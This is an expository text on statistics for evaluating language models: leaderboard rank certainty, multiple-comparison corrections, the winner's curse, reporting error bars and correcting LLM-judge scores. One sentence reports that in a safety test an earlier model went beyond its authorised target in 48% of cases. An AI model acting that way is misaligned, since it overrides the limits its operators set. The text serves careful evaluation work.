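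Question difficulty carries over to new model families to some extent. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their questions on OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon's Nova family. The average $\tau$ was 0.76 for the adaptive test and 0.58 for random questions. A fixed set of questions chosen for their high discrimination averaged 0.63, but on TruthfulQA it ranked most pairs of models in the wrong order, and the results gave no sign of the error. This is modest evidence, since the comparison ranked only three models.

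If the statistical model is wrong, both the estimated ability and its standard error can be wrong, and asking more questions of the same kind may not help. For example, a strong language model might fail many easy questions because of a formatting fault. An adaptive test would rarely ask it those questions, so the estimate would miss the problem. The ranking method of Balkır and colleagues also compares the models after every answer, using a threshold that is not adjusted for these repeated checks. They acknowledge that the threshold is not adjusted for comparing several models either, and that five equally good models would give at least one false ordering about 18% of the time.

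The inverse-probability methods don't depend on a model of ability. In CELEUS and both of Hsu and Shekhar's constructions, poor predictions widen the interval but don't reduce its coverage. This guarantee applies to the score on the questions in the pool. The experiments approximated the intervals by checking a grid of candidate scores, and the observed coverage was consistent with the stated 95%.

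*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, adds two practical drawbacks. Asking questions one after another takes longer than running them all at once, and models that answer different questions are harder to compare. Giving two models different questions loses the benefit of pairing, and that loss can outweigh the trials saved by choosing adaptively. The survey also notes that random sampling can still be competitive when new models differ greatly from earlier ones.

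Item response theory is therefore best for frequent, low-stakes tests of similar models, such as saved versions from one training run. When a score will support a public claim or a safety decision, the evaluator should use random draws or an inverse-probability correction. If good predictions are available, uniform draws with the correction get most of the benefit with little risk.

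## How certain is the order of a leaderboard?

A ranking of nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, at least one test would show a false difference about 57% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores with equal standard errors. A claim about the whole order therefore needs stricter tests than a claim about one pair chosen in advance.

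The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 36 comparisons is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/36, or 0.14%, which requires a z-score of 3.2 instead of 1.96. The chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even though the tests share models and questions.

*Holm's correction* gives the same guarantee with less strict thresholds. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose $k$ of the 36 differences don't exist. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has accepted at most $36-k$ differences, so the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. By Bonferroni's argument, $k$ tests at that threshold produce a false finding at most 5% of the time.

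### Nine models on MMLU

Chandrahas used the evalci library to apply Holm's correction to MMLU scores from Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models. The nine models scored between 69.4% and 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 6.5% |
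| GPT-4o | Llama 3 405B | 1.8 points | 0.36% |
| Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | 2.2 points | 0.36% |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | 1.5 points | 0.36% |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 6.5% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 points | 0.36% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 points | 0.36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 6.5% |

The software multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons still undecided, rather than lowering the threshold, so that readers can compare the result with 5%. The other 33 comparisons had already passed when the procedure reached the three small gaps. The smallest remaining p-value, multiplied by three, was 6.5%, so that comparison failed. A larger p-value can't get a smaller adjusted value, so the other two gaps were also assigned 6.5%. Each of the three gaps would have been significant if tested alone, with a p-value below 3%.

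The count of three non-significant gaps is probably too high. Meta published only the totals, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. A correlation of 0.1 between the models' results would make all three gaps significant, and correlations between frontier models are usually much higher. With the individual answers, a paired analysis would probably have confirmed the entire order. Meta's table also doesn't show whether all the scores came from the same test set-up, and a correction for multiple comparisons can't fix a difference in set-up.

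### Rank intervals and ties

Once the evaluator has certified some comparisons with a corrected test, counting turns them into a *rank interval* for each model. If there are $M$ models, a model's rank lies between

$$1+(\text{models certified better})\quad\text{and}\quad M-(\text{models certified worse}).$$

In the MMLU example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both have the rank interval 1–2. Llama 3 70B and Nemotron have 5–6, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B have 8–9. The other three models have only one possible rank each. The probability that all nine intervals are correct is at least 95%, because an interval can be wrong only if one of the certified comparisons is wrong.

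Giving models the same rank whenever the data can't separate them doesn't produce consistent groups. Suppose models A, B and C score 80%, 78% and 76%, and a lead must exceed 3 points to count. A and B can't be separated, and neither can B and C, but A counts as better than C. The rank intervals are 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C.

LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, calls two models tied if their rank intervals overlap, which would make A and C tied. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, go down the leaderboard and add each model to the current tier as long as the intervals of all the models in the tier still share a rank. Here all three intervals include rank 2, so the models form a single tier.

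Khosravi and Huo instead define a model's tier as one plus the length of the longest chain of certified wins leading down to it. This puts A and B in tier 1 and C in tier 2. A model never shares a tier with one that is certified better, but B's higher tier doesn't mean that B is certified better than C. Tier 2 means only that at least one model is better, so the model's true rank is 2 or worse.

### Eliminating whole orderings

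Holm's correction still assumes that the results are checked only once, at a planned point. In a simulation by Khosravi and Huo, repeated checks produced false rankings in 30% to 51% of runs. To correct this, they propose *rank confidence sequences*, which give each model a set of possible ranks after every question. With a stated probability, all the sets contain the models' true ranks at every check.

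For each ordered pair of models, the evaluator tracks a betting wealth that measures the evidence for the claim that the first model is better than the second. Then, for every possible ordering of the models, including those with ties, the evaluator averages the wealths of all the claims that would be false under that ordering. With a 5% error rate, the evaluator permanently rules out an ordering once this average reaches 20, and reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

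For the true ordering, the average includes only wealth from bets on false claims. The average is therefore also an e-process, however strongly the models' results depend on each other, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Everything the evaluator reports is true as long as the true ordering has not been ruled out.

Khosravi and Huo give an example with three models and an error rate of 10%, so the threshold is 10. The wealth is 60 for "A is better than C", 42 for "A is better than B" and 5 for "B is better than C". The wealths for the three opposite claims are zero. There are 13 possible orderings:

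| Ordering | Wealths to average | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Remains |
| A, then B and C tied | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | Remains |
| A, then C, then B | 5, 0, 0 | 1.7 | Remains |
| A and B tied, then C | 42, 0, 0, 0 | 10.5 | Out |
| B, then A, then C | 42, 0, 0 | 14 | Out |
| The other eight | | 16.3 to 35.7 | Out |

A tie makes both directions of a comparison false, so some averages have four terms. All three remaining orderings put A first, which certifies A as best. B and C can each be second or third, and both are in tier 2. The evaluator can also make *top-k statements*, which certify that a model is or is not among the best $k$. Here, A is in the top 1 and the others are not. A Bonferroni correction for the six ordered pairs would require a wealth of 60 for each claim, so it would certify A over C but not A over B.

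Eight models can be ordered in 545,835 ways, counting ties, so for longer leaderboards Khosravi and Huo use either a shortcut, which may certify fewer comparisons, or an integer program, which gives the exact answer. On real results from 20 models, the integer program certified an average of only 1.4 more comparisons than the shortcut at the halfway point, out of about 180 to 190 possible ones. Stricter thresholds require relatively few extra questions because wealth grows exponentially. With 395 models, the shortcut requires a wealth of about 3.1 million, but a pair whose wealth grows at a steady rate needs only five times as many questions to reach that level as to reach 20.

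### How much of a ranking can be certified?

In the simulation of repeated looks, rank confidence sequences produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Khosravi and Huo also tested the method on recorded results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, revealing the questions in 50 random orders and checking the ranking after every 1% of a benchmark. The table gives the share of true pairwise differences that the method had certified halfway through the benchmark. The last column gives the share of a full evaluation needed to determine which models are in the top three.

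| Benchmark | Questions | Top 20 models, halfway | All 395 models, halfway | Cost of settling the top three, all 395 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 86% | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 77% | 15.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 78% | 16.7% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 26% | 47.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 48% | 36.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 55% | 27.3% |

Half of a small benchmark provides almost no information about the order of the leading models. Ordering the full set of 395 models is easier because most pairs have scores that are far apart.

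At the halfway point, rank confidence sequences did about as well as fixed-size methods, even though their results remain valid whenever testing stops. Among the top 20 models, they certified at least as many differences as the best fixed-size method on five of the six benchmarks, and trailed by 4 percentage points on TruthfulQA. Fixed-size methods did better earlier. After a quarter of TruthfulQA, Holm's correction had certified 35% of the differences among all 395 models, compared with 19% for rank confidence sequences.

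The "true" order in these experiments is the order of the scores at the end of one complete run. Rank confidence sequences therefore certify nearly all of the order by the last question, while the fixed-size methods treat the benchmark as a sample and remain uncertain. This late advantage doesn't reflect greater statistical power, and it isn't evidence about the order on a new set of questions or in a rerun. Khosravi and Huo also give a version of the method for the population mean, which requires the questions to be independent random draws.

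Both versions need a list of models fixed in advance, because a new entrant changes every possible ordering. Every model must also answer the questions in the same order, and that order can't depend on the results. This rules out the adaptive methods in the previous section, although an inverse-probability correction might make them compatible. With the default bets, some close pairs may never be certified, even with an endless supply of questions. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, a lead below about 0.3 points makes the wealth shrink towards zero.

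### Rankings over repeated runs

When developers rerun a fixed benchmark, trial error alone can change the order of the models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models on GSM8K 20 times. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs. Every reversal was among three closely matched models.

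The method estimates the order of the fixed-benchmark means and stays valid after every complete run. The gambler's bets cover the whole benchmark and weight each question or conversation by its share of the score. This weighting matters because A may be better than B on some questions and worse on others, so a gambler who bet more on the questions that suit A could make money even if the two models had the same average.

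After two runs, the method had certified 41 of the 45 pairs on GSM8K. An evaluator can also require every certified lead to exceed a declared margin. The guarantee depends on the runs being independent. Runs with different random seeds can still be dependent, for example if they share a cache of earlier answers.

### Dropping models early

An evaluator who only wants to know the top three can stop testing a model once it is certain whether that model belongs there. Khosravi and Huo call this *retiring* a model. The wealth of every pair that includes the retired model stays at its current value and still counts in the averages. The error guarantee still holds because a gambler may stop betting at any time without gaining an unfair advantage.

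In a simulation with 20 models and 5,000 questions, settling the top three this way took 22% of the testing in a full evaluation. Testing every model until all 20 were settled took 84%. The amount of testing was nearly the same for the top 2 as for the top 16, because the models near the boundary account for most of it. Certifying the complete order took 90%, even with retirement.

The 6.2% figure for MMLU overstates the saving for someone who already knows which models are weak. Testing 395 models at 6.2% takes as much testing as about 24 full evaluations, while determining the top three among only the 20 best models took 31%, or about six full evaluations. A retired model can't return until it has answered the questions it skipped.

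### Searching only for the best model

A buyer with a fixed budget may need to find only one good model. Computer scientists call this problem *best-arm identification*, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to human evaluation of translations, where every judgement is expensive. One of the paper's rules starts by testing every model, then picks the next model to test with a probability proportional to one divided by its current rank. With ten models, the leader gets 34% of the remaining judgements and the last model gets 3.4%.

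That rule keeps testing a leader even when its lead is already clear. Zouhar and colleagues therefore propose a rule that picks the model whose next result should most increase certainty about the order, with extra weight on the top places.

Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, always test the model with the highest upper confidence limit. They narrow the confidence intervals by predicting missing results from patterns across models and questions, and keep the estimates unbiased with an inverse-probability correction. To find the best model 95% of the time, their method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than the same search without predictions. Another method, from *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), chooses which questions to label, and found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8%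 fewer labels than the strongest alternative on each of 23 datasets.

These searches need fewer samples than certifying a ranking because they collect little information about the other models. They also return a winner when the budget runs out, even if the top two are too close to separate. That is acceptable for a buyer, since picking a model that is 0.1 points worse does little harm, but it doesn't justify claiming that the winner is better.

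### Rankings from votes

Some leaderboards use pairwise votes, in which a person or a language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. LMArena reports each model's estimated rank and the range of ranks it could have. The site used to report only the best rank in that range, which favoured models with few votes because their uncertain scores left a high rank possible.

Votes arrive continuously, and a site may choose the next pair based on earlier votes. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) build an e-process for each pair, so the certified order remains valid no matter when or how often it is checked. Their method, SERPANT, picks pairs as in a tournament, concentrating votes on the models that are hardest to separate, and can also identify the top $k$. Khosravi and Huo explain that it applies a Bonferroni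 correction over all ordered pairs and then adds the comparisons that follow logically. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, it adds that A ranks above C.

That last step assumes that preferences are consistent. A majority of votes could favor A over B, B over C and C over A, in which case no ranking fits all three results. Benchmark scores can't form such a cycle, because each model has a single average.

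### Why the top score is too high

The highest score on a leaderboard is usually too high, even when each model's score is right on average, because ranking by score selects for luck as well as ability. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have most overestimated the prize.

Suppose ten equally good models, each with a population mean of 75%, answer the same 500 questions, and the correlation between their results is 0.5. The highest of the ten scores will be 77.1% on average. With a hundred such models, it will be 78.4% on average. This upward bias in the top score is smaller when one model is clearly ahead, because that model would rank first without luck.

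Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by resampling the questions. They draw $m$ questions with replacement from a benchmark of $N$, where $m$ is smaller than $N$, and rank all the models on this sample. They then subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. They average this difference over thousands of samples and multiply it by $\sqrt{m/N}$ to adjust for the smaller sample size, which gives the correction for first place. The same procedure gives a correction for every other place.

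The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because some leaderboard gaps are due to chance. An ordinary bootstrap treats those gaps as real, which makes close models look easier to separate than they are and understates the bias. In a smaller sample, the random variation is larger than these gaps, so the models change places more often. Xu and colleagues draw 268 questions from a benchmark of 500.

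When applied to 173 entries from a February 2026 snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the correction lowers the score of the two agents tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%. Third place falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark of only 50 questions.

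Xu and colleagues' tier rule puts 13 entries in the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified when it uses intervals that contain 80% of each model's ranks across the samples. With 99% intervals, the leading tier grows to 29.

To check the correction, they ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark and scored them again on the other half. With the correction, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction removed most of the average upward bias, reducing it from 1.41 to 0.21 points. Most of the ordinary uncertainty remained, as the typical size of the error in any one winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

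If a developer privately tests 20 versions of a model and submits only the best, its score contains a selection bias that nobody can estimate from the public results. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen model again on new questions, since its luck with the old ones won't carry over. If the goal is only to estimate the model's mean score on that fixed benchmark, a fresh run on the same questions is enough.

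## What should a published score state?

An accuracy of 73.2% could come from 30 correct answers out of 41 or 3,660 out of 5,000. The 95% Wilson interval is 58.1% to 84.3% in the first case and 72.0% to 74.4% in the second. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) uses the same percentage, reported alone, as an example of an uninformative result.

A published score should also state whether its interval is for the fixed-benchmark mean or the population mean, how many questions, groups and trials the interval is based on, and which formula and confidence level the evaluator used. Even a prominent report can use the wrong formula. Miller found that Meta's Llama 3 paper applied the formula for right-or-wrong answers to F1 scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

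### Two example reports

This invented report describes a comparison with a fixed sample size:

> Models A and B each answered the same 500 questions four times. The questions come in 100 independent groups of five. A scored 72.4% (standard error 2.2 points, 95% interval 68.1% to 76.7%). B scored 67.4% (standard error 2.3 points, 95% interval 62.9% to 71.9%). A's lead is 5.0 points (paired standard error 2.0 points, 95% interval 1.1 to 8.9), and the correlation between the scores is 0.60. These figures estimate the population mean. The intervals use the normal approximation, and the standard errors are clustered by group. For these 500 questions alone, each score has a standard error of 0.6 points. The evaluators chose the sample size and planned this single comparison before the run. Both models had the same prompt, a temperature of 1 and no tools, and a program checked their answers against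 the key. The attached file contains every result.

The two models' intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero. Without the paired difference, readers could not tell that A's lead is established. The results file lets other evaluators make the same paired comparison with later models.

An adaptive run needs a few more details:

> Models A and B each answered the same independent questions once, in random order. The evaluators planned to test the difference after every 200 questions, up to 1,000, and to stop early if the two-sided p-value fell below 1.58%, Pocock's threshold for five tests and a total error rate of 5%. The first three p-values were 26%, 7.1% and 0.7%, so they stopped after 600 questions. A scored 61.0% and B scored 55.5%. Only A was correct on 92 questions, and only B on 59. A's lead is 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 10.4, adjusted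 for all five planned tests. The lead is probably an overestimate, because the evaluators stopped when it became significant. The figures estimate the population mean. The prompt, settings and grading were the same as in the first report, and the evaluators published the plan before the run.

This interval extends 2.41 paired standard errors each way, the z-score for Pocock's threshold. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of 1.5 to 9.5 points, which is too narrow for a run with several looks. If the evaluators had stopped at a precision target, they would need to state the target and whether they reached it or ran out of money. With a confidence sequence, they could check the results whenever they liked, but they would still need to name the method and its error rate.

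Publishing the plan in advance prevents an evaluator from presenting an improvised stop as a planned one. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends such *preregistration*. It advises evaluators to document and approve the experiments, and draft the report, before setting up the model for testing.

### Standard errors or 95% intervals?

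Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score. It takes up little space, and readers can use it to calculate a confidence interval at any level or to compare scores from two separate reports.

On a chart, however, standard errors are easy to misread. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that a bar of one standard error each way contains the true value only about 68% of the time, while viewers assume it is nearly certain to. In the fixed-size example, such bars would run from 70.2% to 74.6% for A and from 65.1% to 69.7% for B, so they wouldn't overlap, although the 95% intervals do. If two equally good models answer separate sets of questions, there is about a 16% chance that their one-standard-error bars won't overlap.

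When error bars show 95% intervals, requiring that they not overlap is a much stricter test than the usual 5% one, so viewers may miss real differences. These bars are still a better choice for a chart than standard error bars, because viewers who rely on overlap will make fewer false claims. A chart meant to show which model is better should plot the paired difference with its own interval.

Standard errors work well in tables for large benchmarks. For small ones, the evaluator should print the interval itself, because readers can't reconstruct it from the standard error. For example, the standard error is zero after a perfect score.

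Arawjo also suggests replacing error bars with a band that is solid across the 95% interval and fades towards the limits of the 99.9% interval. The idea comes from 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher, in which people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bands than from bar charts with error bars. Viewers of the bar charts tended to treat the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values.

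### What developers and evaluators report

Arawjo looked at how several organisations label their error bars:

| Organisation | What the bars or ± figures show | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Bootstrap sampling within problems" | Could be standard errors or intervals |
| Google DeepMind, for a mathematics system | Standard errors | Easy to mistake for 95% intervals |
| Scale AI | A "range" | No definition |
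| Epoch AI | Standard errors | Labelled in only two views of the data |
| METR | 95% intervals, clearly labelled | Almost too faint to see |

Anthropic's label suggests that the bars leave out the variation from the choice of questions, because resampling within problems keeps the questions fixed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, and states which one each test used. It describes Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars". Most figures for other developers' models come from those developers' publications or public leaderboards, and a paired comparison would require those models' answers to each question. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5 also took other developers' figures from such sources,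 and it averaged Anthropic's own coding scores over five trials at maximum reasoning effort.

OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra around the launch in September 2026. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI replied that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items for this benchmark. Without that number, readers can't tell whether noise could explain the change. If the two figures came from independent runs, they would differ by 1.3 standard errors with 200 questions per run and by 4.0 with 2,000.

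OpenAI's announcement also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Picking the highest of several results biases the score upward, just as picking the top model on a leaderboard does.

The number of trials matters most when a model never fails. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one safety test, compared with 48% for an earlier model. Zero failures in 20 independent trials would give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 14% on the failure rate, while zero in 1,000 would give 0.3%. OpenAI later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

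Some independent leaderboards give more detail. AA-3D, which tests models on building interactive 3D scenes, publishes 95% intervals and the number of tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives the leader's interval as 1,246 to 1,297, based on 55 tasks. The upper limit of the second model's interval is 1,232. But the leaderboard doesn't show when the leader was evaluated, so it is harder to check whether the model or its set-up has changed since.

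Official guidance now recommends reporting uncertainty but leaves most details to evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. In February, NIST's *New Report* presented separate guidance on statistical models, which advises evaluators to define the kind of accuracy they measure and disclose their assumptions. NAAIMES recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and recording the number of trials, the settings and the company that hosted the model. It doesn't specify a confidence level or explain how to report a run that stopped early.

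### Errors outside the interval

A 95% interval covers chance variation in the questions and answers under one set-up, but changing the set-up can change the score much more. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with an especially powerful harness (the software and tools through which a model works) and 63% with the standard one. The 95% interval around either score would not include the other.

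A report should also state how the evaluator scored questions that a model's safeguards blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards stopped some test prompts from reaching the model. Evaluators could count these as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. If the safeguards blocked 5% of the questions and the older model solved 60% of those, letting it answer would raise the score by 3 points. NAAIMES also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and calculating the final score on another, since tuning a prompt to the test questions will make the score too high.

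Leaked questions are harder to detect. If a model learned the answers during training, it can get a high score with a narrow interval, and more leaked questions will narrow the interval further. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, notes that the model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Leakage may explain part of that drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. Keeping the questions secret is a stronger safeguard. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that began in July 2026 and tests models on data that their developers can't access.

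Faulty answer keys bias scores too. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and a model answers 90% of questions correctly, whether or not the key is right. If its answers never match a wrong key, it will score 85.5%, however many questions the benchmark has. A perfect model would score 95%, so a score of 99% would suggest that the model had learned the faulty keys. NIST suggests using estimates of question difficulty to find questions that may be faulty. A question is worth checking if strong models are marked wrong on it and weak ones are marked right.

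### Correcting for an automated judge

When answers can't be checked against a simple answer key, evaluators often use another language model as a judge. The judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of the share of good answers, unless the judge makes no errors or the bad answers it passes happen to cancel out the good ones it fails.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's answers. Human graders have found that it accepts 90% of good answers (its *sensitivity*, $q_1$) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its *specificity*, $q_0$). If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

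$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)=0.9\,\theta+0.2\,(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.60+0.80-1}{0.80+0.90-1}=57.1\%.$$

The correction is small here only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With the same judge, a model with 20% good answers would get a pass rate of 34%, and one with 90% would get 83%. Measured differences between models would also be 30% smaller than the true ones.

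The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human grades. If 100 bad answers went into the specificity estimate, its standard error is 4 points. A true specificity of 76% instead of 80% would lower the corrected score from 57.1% to 54.5%, even if the pass rate were exactly right. Lee and colleagues therefore include three sources of error in the variance:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{pass}}^2+\hat\theta^2\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{sens}}^2+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{spec}}^2}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

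The three terms contain the ordinary standard errors of the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. In the next table, the judge grades 1,000 answers, and humans graded 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the judge's error rates.

| Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected pass rate | 60.0% | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| Corrected, treating the judge's error rates as known | 57.1% | 52.8% to 61.5% |
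| Corrected, with uncertain error rates | 57.1% | 49.1% to 65.2% |
| Same, with unlimited answers graded by the judge | 57.1% | 50.4% to 63.9% |

The full interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the uncorrected one. Having the judge grade more answers barely helps, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades. (Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary results to each count, as in the Agresti-Coull interval, which changes these figures slightly.)

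Comparing two models with the same judge requires another assumption, that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is good. Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator can then reuse the judge's error rates on new answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing them can fail badly when one model's mistakes are more convincing than another's. For example, suppose 60% of model A's answers and 55% of model B's are good. The judge accepts 90% of good answers from both, but rejects 80% of A's bad answers and only 60% of B's. The pass rates are 62% for A and 67.5% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 67.9% for B, so B appears to lead by almost 8 points even though it is the worse model.

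Fiedler found such a reversal on real data, in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. For one of the judges, Mistral Large, the denominator of the correction (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A value of zero would mean the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often. Evaluators should therefore have humans grade a sample of each model's answers, and publish this figure for each model with its own interval.
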